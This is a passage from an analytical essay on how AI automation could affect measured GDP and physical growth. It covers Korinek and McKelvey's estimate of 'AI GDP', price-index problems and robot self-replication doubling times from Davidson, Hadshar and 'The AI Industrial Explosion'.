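New goods can also make GDP grow faster. If productivity in making the second good in the 2025 example had tripled every year instead of stopping, people would have spent nearly everything on that good, and GDP growth would have approached 200% a year. Trammell said in that forum discussion that it would be surprising if new goods alone outweighed the direct boost to growth from automation, and that they could just as well add to it.

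In an August 2026 essay, Trammell estimates a roughly one in three chance that some good in fixed supply permanently holds GDP growth to less than ten times today's rate. Such goods might include natural resources, unspoilt beaches, historical artefacts, clear flight paths for private jets, some aspects of government, and the human touch. Several of these would hold back GDP but not production. Trammell points out that a ban on renting out beaches and historical artefacts would remove them from GDP and let growth explode again, though nobody would be better off.

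In the other two-thirds of cases, machines eventually make everything, or at least enough good substitutes for everything else. With homothetic preferences, the economy would then grow about as fast as robots could build more robots, which Trammell thinks could be millions of times faster than today's growth. Because preferences aren't homothetic, the essay gives an enormous range for the peak growth rate. The middle half of the range runs from ten times today's rate to a trillion times, which leaves a one in four chance that growth peaks below ten times today's rate. The total probability of a peak no higher than that is therefore

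1/3 + (1/4 × 2/3) = 1/2

That puts Trammell's median forecast for the peak right at Davidson's 30% threshold for explosive growth.

Goods in fixed supply account for two-thirds of the probability that growth peaks below that level. New goods can account for at most the remaining third (one-sixth of the total probability), which also covers every other reason a fully automated economy might grow slowly.

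## What would GDP show if the AI economy had its own accounts?

Trammell's models of a fully automated economy assume that people are the only consumers. GDP is human-centred in much the same way. In his review of Davidson's report, Korinek thought GDP could therefore miss most of what happens in an economy full of AI systems.

### Two islands

Most of what AI systems use is an intermediate good, so GDP doesn't count it separately. Korinek pointed out that AI could reduce real human GDP if its demand for energy raised energy prices and forced people to use less.

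Korinek illustrated this with two imaginary islands that trade with each other. Humans live on one and sell simple goods such as oil, using technology that hardly changes. AIs live on the other and sell services, using technology that doubles every year. The humans are amazed by the services but spend only a small part of their budgets on them, and they pay more for energy each year. Human GDP therefore grows modestly, while a similar measure on the AI island almost doubles every year. Korinek thought this could go on indefinitely, and one of his central scenarios was an AI take-off alongside a fairly stagnant human economy.

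As a hypothetical example, if people spend 3% of their budgets on AI services and the quantity doubles, that adds 3 percentage points to their real consumption growth. If they spend 6% on energy and have to cut their use by a fifth, they lose 1.2 points. The net gain is 1.8 points, however fast the AI island is growing. AI services must keep getting cheaper about as fast as their quantity grows, or their share of spending would rise and human GDP would grow faster.

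The story depends heavily on the islands being separate. Actual GDP includes investment in data centres, even those that serve only other AI systems. A booming AI economy would therefore leave GDP growth modest only if its investment stayed a small share of spending or took place somewhere GDP didn't cover.

### Value added or absorption?

Separate accounts for AI could measure two things that are easy to confuse. A value-added account treats AI as an industry, adding up what it produces and subtracting what it buys from everyone else. An "absorption" account, to use Korinek's word, treats AI systems as final users, like households, and adds up the resources that go into running and improving them.

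Suppose the AI sector sells $100 of services to people and ordinary firms, makes $60 of new models for its own use, and buys $40 of electricity. Its value added is $100 + $60 − $40, or $120. Its absorption is $60 + $40, or $100. If engineers then halve the electricity it needs, value added rises to $140 and absorption falls to $80.

A value-added account mostly regroups activity that GDP already includes, such as the sale of a chatbot subscription. An absorption account increases total GDP because it reclassifies the $40 of electricity from an intermediate good to a final one.

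Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, applied a rough version of the absorption account to American data from 2018, when GDP was $20.4 trillion a year. Korinek labelled household consumption as human absorption (68% of GDP), investment as machine absorption (18%) and government spending as shared (17%). The shares add up to more than 100% because the United States imports more than it exports. The 18% overstates machine absorption because investment includes new houses, which mostly shelter people, but also understates it because most of what AI systems use is in firms' running costs, which these figures leave out.

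### Should AI systems count as final users?

The argument for counting them starts from the fact that GDP treats a waiter's lunch as a final good, though the waiter couldn't work without it, but treats a robot's electricity as an intermediate good. Korinek told the Darden School of Business that "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity", but that the economic function is the same.

Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, built a model without this asymmetry. Humans and machines both absorb resources to maintain and improve themselves or to multiply, and both supply work. In the simplest version,

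Xₕ + Xₘ = F(AₕLₕ, AₘLₘ, T)

where Xₕ and Xₘ are what humans and machines absorb, Lₕ and Lₘ are the work they supply, Aₕ and Aₘ are how productive that work is, and T is something in fixed supply, such as land or energy. F is the amount that the economy can produce from these inputs. The size of each population then depends on how much it absorbs.

When machines aren't very productive, having more of them leaves less for people. More productive machines make enough extra output to support more people too. But a scarce T can still set off a race for resources, and the model allows for an economy in which machines work only to maintain and multiply machines. GDP wouldn't clearly show whether the economy was heading that way, because investment in data centres could raise GDP while people's share of land and energy shrank. An absorption account would show people's shrinking share directly.

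The model also explains why real growth could differ between machines and people. Producing what people consume relies more on human labour than producing what machines absorb, so what machines absorb gets cheaper faster. The same increase in spending therefore buys a larger real increase for machines than for people.

One objection is that absorbing resources is a very weak criterion. Korinek notes in his slides that it doesn't require consciousness, and he gives bees, human organs and humanity as a whole as examples of agents in the usual sense of "goal-oriented entities". A furnace absorbs coal, and nobody thinks GDP should count the coal as the furnace's consumption. In an earlier interview, Korinek estimated that the economy of artificially intelligent agents had grown at double-digit rates for a decade while the human economy almost stagnated, but he treated firms such as Google and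 Facebook as the agents. People used those firms' services and owned their shares, so the estimate is better evidence about the technology industry than about machines as consumers.

Another problem is that an AI agent's spending, unlike a household's, may not show what it values. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) discusses AI agents that could carry out long tasks with little supervision and deal with one another as well as with people. If a company gives such an agent a budget for cloud computing, the agent's purchases reflect what the company wants. They would reveal something about the agent's own wants only if it had wants and its own money to spend on them.

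Demand between AI systems would also need filtering. Suppose an agent writes a report and pays a second agent $1 to check it. The second agent pays a third $1 to check its work, and so on for a thousand payments. The payments add up to $1,000, but the customer has one report. Ordinary GDP cancels these payments because each is a cost to the agent that makes it. If GDP treated every agent as a final user, it would count every payment, and two agents could raise it without limit by trading with each other.

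Accountants could count only what AI systems buy from outside the AI sector, such as electricity and chips. That would stop endless checking within the sector from inflating the total, but it wouldn't separate what a system uses for itself from what it uses to serve a customer. Accountants make that distinction for people by treating purchases by households as final and purchases by firms as intermediate, but they can't do the same for AI systems, which have no households.

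The case for including AI systems would be much stronger if their lives could go well or badly for them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) defines economic value by its contribution to the flourishing of people and communities, within the planet's limits. It leaves AI systems out for now but says this should change if they become "credible welfare subjects". Even then, electricity use would be a poor guide to their welfare, just as food spending is a poor guide to ours.

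For now, an absorption account is useful for showing where resources go, but there is little reason to call the result consumption. Economists can build a value-added account without settling any of these questions, and of the two accounts, they have estimated only this one in detail for modern AI.

### How Korinek and McKelvey estimate AI GDP

National accountants track activities that cut across industries by building "satellite accounts", which apply the normal rules of GDP to a chosen part of the economy. The BEA has published one for the marine economy, which made up 1.8% of American GDP in 2022. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) describes how the BEA could do the same for AI. The main obstacle is a lack of data. Although the tables behind American GDP are detailed enough to distinguish three types of powered circular saw blade for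 woodworking, they have no category that contains only AI.

Korinek and McKelvey avoid this problem by starting from electricity. Their estimate has five steps:

1. **Computing power.** They take projections of how much electricity American data centres use for AI. Using data on which chips the data centres contain and how much power each type draws, they work out how many hours the chips run. Measured in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, computing power rose from 1.09 million in 2023 to 3.41 million in 2024 and 10.7 million in 2025.
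2. **Spending.** They multiply the hours by what it costs to rent each type of chip. This gives $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, including an imputed rent for chips that companies own.
3. **Training and inference.** They assume that half the computing power goes to inference, which means running finished models for users, and half to training and other research.
4. **The price of inference.** They use the lowest price at which customers could buy a given level of benchmark performance on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The price per token, or word fragment, fell by about 97% a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens. But models' answers also got 2.2 times longer each year. Allowing for that, the price fell by 94% a year, and a dollar bought about 16 times as much.
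5. **The efficiency of training.** They use an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed standard falls by about two-thirds a year. Each unit of computing power therefore does about three times as much training as it did a year earlier.

In 2025, spending on inference rose 2.4-fold. Multiplying that increase by 16 gives about 39 times as much inference. Computing power for training rose 3.1-fold, and better algorithms bring the increase in training to nearly ninefold. Averaging the two growth rates, as a Laspeyres index does, gives 2,271% growth in AI production. A Fisher index of the same two figures would give about 1,750%.

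Korinek and McKelvey use the island analogy again to get from production to AI GDP. They subtract electricity and human labour as imports, and count AI services bought by people and ordinary firms as exports. AI services that AI companies use in their own research stay on the island and aren't counted separately, which removes much of the trade between AI systems that an absorption account would have to filter out. Training a model counts as investment because the model will produce services later.

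New chips also count as investment, but people on the other island make them, so they count as imports too and the two entries cancel. The BEA economists would set the boundary between the two economies differently, since they list chip manufacturing among the main parts of AI production.

The table gives the results in billions of dollars at current prices, followed by an index of real AI GDP.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
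|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 18.5 | 45.2 | 109.6 |
| AI services | 27.7 | 67.8 | 164.4 |
| Minus electricity | 2.3 | 5.9 | 11.9 |
| Minus labour | 1.9 | 4.7 | 11.3 |
| **Nominal AI GDP** | **41.9** | **102.5** | **250.7** |
| **Real AI GDP (2023 = 100)** | **100** | **2,700** | **74,445** |

Nominal AI GDP grew by about 145% a year, and by 2025 it was similar to the revenue of American passenger airlines. Real AI GDP grew by 2,600% in 2024 and 2,658% in 2025, or roughly 27-fold each year. It grew faster than AI production because the calculation subtracts inputs, which grew much more slowly. For example, if output at fixed prices rises from 10 to 200 while inputs rise from 2 to 5, output grows 20-fold, but value added rises from 8 to 195, which is more than 24-fold.

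Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, and Anthropic is one of the main companies in the sector the paper measures. The paper discloses this and says Korinek did the work in his roles at the University of Virginia and the Peterson Institute for International Economics. McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada.

### What the nominal figure contains

The $251 billion is a multiple of estimated spending on computing power more than a direct measurement of AI companies' business. Korinek and McKelvey assume that AI services sell for 1.5 times the cost of the computing power behind them, and that the labour to provide them costs 10% as much as that computing power. They keep these ratios and the half-and-half split the same in all three years, so nominal AI GDP is always about 1.14 times spending on computing power, and the two grow at almost the same rate. Because the ratios are fixed, the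 estimate can't show whether AI companies became more or less profitable.

Most of the total is also a return on hardware. In 2025, computing power was worth $219 billion, of which electricity and data-centre staff accounted for about $12 billion. The remaining $207 billion was the return on chips and data centres, including the cost of replacing them as they wear out. The value that AI companies added by selling services, after paying their staff, was only about $44 billion. If the AI island rented its chips from the human island instead of owning them, the rent would be an import and AI GDP would shrink to roughly that $44 billion, even though the same machines would be doing the same work.

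Treating the chips as the island's own is a reasonable convention. GDP works similarly for real countries, and Ireland's includes large profits that belong to foreign shareholders. But AI GDP is very different from the income of AI systems, which own nothing. In Korinek's story, the AIs use AI GDP to measure their own well-being, whereas the 2026 estimate covers an industry whose profits go to people.

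Training makes up another $110 billion of gross output. GDP counts investment before subtracting the loss in value of older assets, and AI models lose value quickly. If customers can buy the same performance a year later for a few percent of the price, a large part of each year's training replaces obsolete models. A net measure would subtract that loss and could be much lower.

### Does 16 times as much AI mean 16 times the value?

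The growth of real AI GDP depends mostly on the price of inference. Statistical agencies consider a quality-adjusted price fall of 20–30% a year exceptional, and this estimate uses 94%. The table below holds the 2025 increase in spending fixed and changes only the assumed fall in price.

| Assumed fall in the price of inference | Growth in inference output in 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | 142% |
| 30% | 246% |
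| 50% | 385% |
| 94% | about 3,750% |

Output more than doubles even with no improvement in quality, so Korinek and McKelvey are right that the sector is growing extraordinarily fast under any reasonable assumption. But almost all of the difference between that growth and 2,600% comes from treating cheaper benchmark performance as if it were more output.

Conversable Economist objects that such adjustments measure changes in the product but not what those changes are worth to buyers. Faster and more capable AI may be valuable up to a point, after which further improvements matter less. As a comparison, the blog notes that the official price of a computer with 2005 characteristics had fallen by about three-quarters by 2018, but few people would still have wanted one. Korinek and McKelvey accept that benchmarks may not translate into economic value, and add that some customers use powerful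 models for simple tasks or use AI where it barely helps.

One reply to this objection is that benchmark performance could matter little for a long time and then a lot, if models become good enough to do a job without a person checking the result. A price index that values each step up in performance equally would overstate growth before that point and could understate it afterwards. The paper similarly suggests that AI capacity could build up with little visible effect and then abruptly start to show up in GDP.

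The split of spending between training and inference matters less. The paper's method would put growth in AI production in 2025 at about 1,500% if inference took a quarter of spending in both years, and at about 3,000% if it took three-quarters. Growth is enormous in either case, but the range is too wide to justify the four-digit precision of 2,271%.

The paper also estimates spending from the cost of producing AI but adjusts it with the prices customers pay, and the two may not be consistent. If companies cut prices by accepting lower profits, the fall in price would exaggerate how much more a dollar of computing power could do. Korinek and McKelvey think profit margins were fairly stable, but say they have little data on them.

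Their method starts from computing power, so it includes free chatbots, which revenue figures miss. Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes more direct evidence, an index based on the number of tokens that AI companies process, which they already record. The index could replace several assumptions about inference, but it would still count a useless answer and a valuable one equally if they were the same length.

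### Selling more for less

The paper also expresses real AI GDP in 2023 dollars. Measured this way, it rose from $42 billion in 2023 to $1.1 trillion in 2024 and $31.2 trillion in 2025, which is more than the GDP of the United States. This calculation values a vast amount of AI as if it were still nearly as scarce as in 2023, so the result doesn't mean that AI has overtaken the rest of the economy.

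The AI island's exports are rapidly getting cheaper relative to its imports. Korinek and McKelvey compare this to the economist Jagdish Bhagwati's "immiserizing growth", in which a country produces so much more of its export that the price collapses and cancels the gain. The AI island hasn't reached that point, since its nominal income still grew 2.4-fold in 2025. That 2.4-fold growth is a better guide than the 27-fold figure to how much more electricity, labour or land the island could buy from people.

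Even within a value-added account, the growth of AI GDP can therefore mean growth in output or growth in purchasing power. The AI economy's output grew about 27-fold by the paper's measure, while its purchasing power grew a little less than 2.4-fold after adjusting for ordinary inflation. The purchasing-power figure is the relevant one for concerns about AI companies outbidding households for energy. The output figure helps show how much AI work the economy could use, to the extent that benchmarks measure useful work.

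### Adding AI GDP to American GDP

An illustrative calculation for 2024–25 shows how the two economies might look in one index. It is not an estimate by Korinek and McKelvey. It deliberately exaggerates by adding AI GDP to ordinary GDP, which already includes much of the sector's value.

According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026), real American GDP grew by 2.1% in 2025. Nominal GDP was about $29.3 trillion in 2024 and $30.8 trillion in 2025. AI GDP was $102.5 billion in 2024 and $250.7 billion in 2025, or 0.35% and 0.81% of the combined economy. Its real quantity grew by a factor of 27.6 (74,445 ÷ 2,700).

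At 2024 prices, the AI output of 2025 would be worth 27.6 × $102.5 billion, or about $2.8 trillion. At 2025 prices, the AI output of 2024 would be worth $250.7 billion ÷ 27.6, or about $9 billion. The index formulas from earlier then give:

| Index | AI output in 2024 | AI output in 2025 | Combined real growth | Points added to 2.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres (2024 prices) | $102 billion | $2,826 billion | 11.4% | 9.3 |
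| Paasche (2025 prices) | $9 billion | $251 billion | 2.9% | 0.8 |
| Fisher (average of the two) | – | – | 7.0% | 4.9 |

The same quantities and prices can therefore add less than one percentage point to growth or more than nine, depending on the index. In most industries the gap between these indexes is small enough to ignore, but it is large here because the price changed so much between the two years.

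The Fisher index is usually a good compromise, but it is less reliable after a change this large. Trammell notes that measuring growth only once per period causes more problems the more prices and quantities change between measurements. If the AI sector grew steadily through the year and statisticians chained the Fisher index monthly instead of annually, the sector would add about 1.9 percentage points to growth. Even with every quality adjustment accepted, the AI sector would have roughly doubled American growth in 2025, from about 2% to about 4%.

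Korinek and McKelvey estimate that official growth figures could be missing at most two percentage points in 2024 and four in 2025, if the quality improvements in AI pass directly into the final goods that firms make with it. The annual Fisher calculation gives similar results. Its figure for 2025 is 4.9 points, of which about half a point comes from higher spending on AI and 4.4 points come from quality improvements. Monthly chaining would reduce the contribution from quality improvements to about 1.4 points.

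The true figure is probably well below any of these. A law firm that gets 16 times as much AI for its money doesn't give its clients 16 times as much legal help. Korinek and McKelvey say they aren't claiming that the gap is now large enough to change headline GDP materially. In *Making AI Count*, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) expect signs of an AI transformation to be hard to find in current statistics.

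### When the AI economy would show up in GDP

Korinek and McKelvey are more concerned about the future. Economists who looked for growth from the internet that GDP had missed found some, but too little to explain the slowdown in measured productivity. Better computers and free websites mostly helped people do things, so their effect was limited by the number of people and the hours in a day. AI could instead replace human work. Buyers might then compare its price with a worker's wage rather than with the price of last year's model. If so, AI prices could stop falling so fast, and growth in the quantity of AI would raise GDP more directly.

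Suppose that after 2025 the price of AI services stays constant, computing power keeps growing by 214% a year, and AI output grows at the same rate, with no further gains from better algorithms. The rest of the economy keeps growing by 2.1% a year. Starting from 0.81% of the combined total, AI would bring overall growth to about 4% in the first year, 7% in the second, 17% in the third and 43% in the fourth. Growth would pass Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, at least in the United States, even though AI output would be growing far more slowly than the 2,600% a year in the paper.

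But by the fourth year, buyers would be spending about $24 trillion a year on AI, considerably more than American employers now pay all their workers. For prices to hold up, AI would have to replace most human work at roughly today's wages, or do valuable new work on the same scale. Companies would also have to produce and power almost 100 times as much computing capacity as in 2025.

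## How fast could physical production grow once machines build machines?

Producing almost 100 times as much computing capacity would take far more chip factories and power stations, and more of the machines that build them. People still do much of the work of building these, so the number of workers limits how fast they can be built. If robots did all of that work, including building more robots, the limit would be how fast machines can make more machines.

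### The basic growth rate

In Trammell and Korinek's simplest model, K machines build sAK new ones a year while dK wear out, so the stock grows at the rate

sA − d

As before, A is how many machines one machine can build in a year, s is the share of output that goes into building more, and d is the share of machines that wears out each year. Suppose the machines are robots that do all the work. If A is 1.5, s is 60% and d is 10%, their number grows by 80% a year. If people kept the robots busy with cooking and cleaning, so that s was only 20%, growth would fall to 20%. If s were below about 7%, the robots would wear out faster than they built replacements.

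At 80% growth a year, 1,000 robots become about 19,000 in five years. Better designs would raise A. If A rose by 20% a year, growth would increase from 80% in the first year to 177% in the fifth, and there would be about 53,000 robots after five years.

The formula is this simple because "robot" stands for everything that goes into making a robot, including mines, power stations and factories. Two robotic arms might assemble a third in a day, but A would still be low if the factory around them took years to build. Estimating A for the whole production system is the hard part.

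Trammell and Korinek point out that the stock of machines can grow at sA − d as long as machines do all the work of making machines, even if consumer goods still require human labour. In one special case, people and machines each earn a fixed share of the income from making consumer goods. If the machines' share is a third, 80% annual growth in machines raises consumption by about 22% a year. Physical production would then be growing explosively while consumption growth stayed below Davidson's 30% threshold.

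### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how such growth might begin. At first, people would still do the manual work under AI direction. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones, and AI would use the recordings to advise each of them and reorganise whole factories. Robots would later replace the workers and run factories that build more robots. Eventually much smaller machines would take over, because small things are quicker to build.

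In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar suggest that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to two times as much as the average one, so AI might double output by bringing everyone up to their level or beyond. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, so bringing the others up to their level could triple output. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI could also double the manual workforce. Multiplying these gains gives 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to ten.

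This estimate looks high. A well-directed crew can't get ten times as much steel out of the same furnaces, so much of the gain would come only with new equipment. The threefold gain from better-run firms is also doubtful. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts on how fast an automated economy could grow, cites American data showing that a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. It attributes only about a third of the differences between plants to things AI could improve, such as management.

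For the robot stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long the stock of robots would take to double with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to run it. One method uses data on factories. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so they would need about two years to add as much value as those are worth. Paying for robot labour would lengthen the doubling time, but robots could work day and night, and AI might make the factories two to four times as productive. This method gives a doubling time of a year or less.

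The other method starts from one humanoid robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so if it cost $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small part of the factory's cost, because owners might spread that cost over ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the number of factories would have to double too. Allowing for this lengthens the payback time to one to two years, and removing the cost of human engineers and managers shortens it to about one year.

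Davidson and Hadshar rightly give this second method less weight because it depends on today's wages, and manual work would no longer sell for $40,000 a year once robots did most of it. Their conclusions also vary a little, as the main text suggests about a year and the appendix ends with "a few years". Production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled about every two years at times of high demand, so fast doubling is realistic for a single product, but doubling everything that the product depends on is much harder.

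### Getting faster with experience

The cost of making something usually falls as total production grows, a relationship economists call an experience curve. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production must double before costs halve. The estimates are 1 to 2.5 doublings for hardware, 2 to 10 for energy, and about 3 for the economy as a whole. The only estimate they found for robots came from the investment firm ARK Invest, which didn't provide its raw data. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

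If the growth rate doubles every time the number of robots doubles three times, it is proportional to the number of robots raised to the power of one third. Roodman's model of economic history has the same form, but with a power of 0.55, so the growth rate doubles after just under two doublings of the economy. Both models reach infinity in a finite time unless something stops the growth.

Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to be the limit. If humanoid robots ran on 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth and used as little power as a human body, there could be 100 trillion of them. Manufacturers have made fewer than 100,000 so far, which leaves room for about 30 doublings. If the growth rate doubles with every three doublings of the robot population, the population's doubling time would fall from a year to a few hours, or to a few days if it takes five.

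I think these figures exaggerate the speed-up because they start from a product that hardly anyone makes yet. Steelworks and power stations already exist in large numbers, so they have fewer doublings left in which to get cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that other equipment could hold back growth. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could increase the energy that people capture about 3,000-fold, which is fewer than 12 doublings. The table shows what would happen if the whole industrial economy grew by that much, starting with a one-year doubling time.

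| Doublings needed to double the growth rate | Time to grow 3,000-fold | Doubling time by then |
|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 11.6 years | 1 year |
| Five | 6.2 years | 74 days |
| Three | 4.5 years | 25 days |
| One | 2 years | 3 hours |

With the economy's average experience curve, the doubling time falls to a few weeks, not a few hours. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that the curve should depend on how intelligent the producers are. If superintelligent AI learned much more than people do from each doubling of cumulative production, the bottom row would be more accurate.

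### How fast can an economy copy its own machinery?

*The AI Industrial Explosion* is more thorough. It uses official input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. The method goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann.

Suppose an economy has only steelworks and machine factories that use the same kind of machine. In a year, a machine in a steelworks makes ten tonnes of steel, and a machine in a factory turns 20 tonnes of steel into two new machines. Each new machine therefore takes a year of one machine's time in the steelworks and half a year in the factory. An economy with 600 machines builds the most new ones by putting 400 in steelworks and 200 in factories. The steelworks make 4,000 tonnes of steel a year, which the factories turn into 400 new machines. If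 60 old ones wear out, the stock grows by 340, or 57%.

The wrong mix slows growth. With 300 machines in each sector, the steel would run out after 300 new machines, and growth would be 40%. Improving only one sector also has a limited effect. Even if the factories could assemble machines instantly, each new one would still take a year of work in the steelworks, so growth could never exceed 100% a year.

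For many industries, the balance is

x = Ux + Wx + gCx

where x lists each industry's output and g is the growth rate. U is a table of the goods that industries use up per unit of output, W is what they need to replace worn-out equipment, and C is the equipment they need to produce each unit of output per year. The largest g that balances the equation is the maximum growth rate, and the matching x gives the mix of industries that achieves it.

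The series solves this for 398 American industries, plus one that makes robots and one that runs data centres. It assumes that robots and AI do all the work but production methods otherwise stay the same. A robot body costs $30,000 in the main case. The table gives the doubling time in years, with each row adding a further cost or delay.

| | Equipment used as now | Used as in a wartime emergency | Used every hour of the week |
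|---|---|---|---|
| Free robots and AI | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Costlier mining, less fossil fuel | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction and delivery take time | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The series' estimate for an automated economy falls between the last two columns, so such an economy would double roughly once a year if it reinvested everything. The bottom row instead sets consumption using a standard economic model of saving, which gives growth of 26%, 38% or 77% a year, depending on how intensively the equipment is used. Physical output could therefore grow as slowly as 26% a year even with every job automated.

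The result doesn't depend much on the price of robots. If they cost ten times as much and needed ten times as much computing power, the doubling time in the second row would still be 1.5 years with emergency use. The result also holds outside the United States. With free robots and less detailed tables, the average doubling time across 16 rich countries is 1.3 years, ranging from one year in France to 1.8 in Germany.

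With free labour, the American economy of 1947 could have copied itself more than twice as fast as today's. Since then, firms have saved labour by using more machinery for each unit of output. Cheap robot labour would make some of the old methods attractive again, because a steel mill with more workers and less machinery needs less capital. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that combining old methods with better management, less durable equipment and no offices could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

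### Getting there from today's economy

No country could grow this fast immediately, because none has the right mix of industries. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery would rise from 1.1% of American output to 17%, and construction from 5% to nearly 20%. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the quickest way to reach that mix without reducing anyone's consumption. Along that route, machinery and metals double within months. Under plausible assumptions about saving and construction times, energy takes four to five years to double, then only about two more years to double again.

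The change wouldn't need the whole country's support. In a simpler version of the model, investors put a fixed share of GDP into a separate robot economy that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they put in 13%, and in about 12 years if they put in 0.1%. Compounding makes up for most of the difference in investment, but both results depend on the robot economy being able to buy whatever it needs and on nobody stopping it.

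### Why energy is the tightest sector

In the steel example, each new machine took a year of work in the steelworks, which capped growth however fast the factories were. Every real industry sets a similar limit, called its payback time. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts this at about 18 days for steel, 29 for machine tools and 41 for oil and gas. If solar panels supplied all the electricity, the payback time for electricity would be 1.6 years. The fastest possible doubling time would then be about 17 months, compared with seven months for the present energy mix. If energy were free, the doubling time would still be five to six months, because machine tools and steel would become the main limits.

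Solar panels do badly partly because manufacturers build them to last for 25 years, which makes little sense in an economy that doubles every few months. The series sketches a replacement made of thin plastic film that only has to last a year. Robots would roll it out over the ground and staple it down, and iron batteries would supply power at night. In about ten days, the system would generate as much energy as it took to make, including 1,000 km of power lines. It could double in about 16 days, allowing for the factories that make it and the time they take to build.

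Nobody has built such a system. One of the battery's catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, and the author relied heavily on the AI model Claude for the design and the estimates of factory size. The calculation also covers only energy. Robots and chips have longer supply chains and, according to the series, might take longer to double.

### Rats, fruit flies and octopuses

Animals offer a rough guide to how fast complicated things can multiply. Davidson and Hadshar note that rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, and they treat "days or weeks" as an upper limit on how fast machines could double. Trammell uses octopuses, which can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, or double every 20 days. He treats this as only a lower bound on the fastest possible rate, because evolution may not have found the quickest method. Robots could also divide the work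 along a specialised supply chain, whereas each octopus egg has to build a whole octopus by itself.

The octopus figure is good evidence that physics allows a body with a brain to multiply very quickly, but much weaker evidence about how fast industry could grow. In a stable wild population, limited food and predators mean that only about two offspring per pair survive to breed. A young octopus also grows by eating protein that other organisms have already made using sunlight, whereas robots would have to start from ore. Some algae double every couple of hours, but as *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out, they can't generate electricity or send energy over long distances. The series predicts that even very small machines would need weeks to double if they have to store and transmit power, or perhaps several days if they can do everything locally.

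### Sunlight and ore

*On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) argues that more efficient technology leads people to use more energy in total, so physical limits rule out explosive growth. Growth can't continue forever on a finite planet, but the limits are still some way off. Trammell and Korinek note that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface.

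Panels rarely capture more than a quarter of that light, and much of it falls on the sea. The plastic panels above would produce about 6,000 terawatts if they covered all the world's land, or 330 times the 18 terawatts that the series gives as current power use. That leaves room for about eight doublings, or five if people kept nine-tenths of the land for other purposes. Nuclear power wouldn't remove the limit, because waste heat on that scale would warm the planet by several degrees. Energy use on Earth could therefore grow explosively, but the growth would last less than a decade at one doubling a year, or six months at the octopus rate. Solar power in space could extend the growth much further.

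Ores get poorer as miners use up the best deposits. Copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that an economy twice the present size would have to use ore with 0.37% copper, and that mines would need 40% more equipment per tonne. An economy ten times the present size would have to use ore with 0.15% copper, and mines would need more than three times as much equipment per tonne as today. Below about 0.1%, copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

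Even so, poorer metal ores reduce the maximum growth rate by only about two percentage points over the first few doublings. The fastest-growing economy consists largely of steel, iron ore is abundant, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Oil is a bigger problem because the remaining supply is enough to build only about one more copy of the world's existing equipment and buildings. The series therefore also models an economy that runs on electricity.

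These estimates stop at ten times the present economy, or a little over three doublings, so they can't show that there would be enough materials for eight. Building about 100 terawatts of the solar design would take more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and other designs might avoid caesium, but each alternative would take time to develop.

Scarce resources could also slow growth without stopping it. In one version of Trammell and Korinek's model, natural resources earn 5% of all income and their supply never grows. Once machines do all the work, growth settles at the rate of technological progress divided by 5%, so progress of 1% a year gives growth of 20% a year. This assumes machines can always partly make up for a shortage of resources, which becomes less plausible as the economy approaches physical limits.

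### Construction times

A half-finished factory uses up steel and machinery but produces nothing. *The AI Industrial Explosion* captures the effect in a simple formula,

g = a × e^(−gT)

where a is the growth rate without delays, T is the delay in years and g is the resulting growth rate, all with continuous compounding. If machines could double in eight months without delays, a six-month wait would raise that to 12 months. If they were ten times as productive, they could double in 25 days without delays, but the same wait would raise that to three months. Delays are therefore a modest problem for an economy that doubles every year and a severe one for an economy that is supposed to double every few weeks.

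Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built one in Shanghai in 168 days. Materials arrive throughout construction, so the average delay between their arrival and the factory's opening is about half the building time. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an average delay of two years for buildings raises the doubling time from about 11 months to 17. Construction would have to be far slower than it is now to bring growth down to a few percent a year.

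### Missing steps in the supply chain

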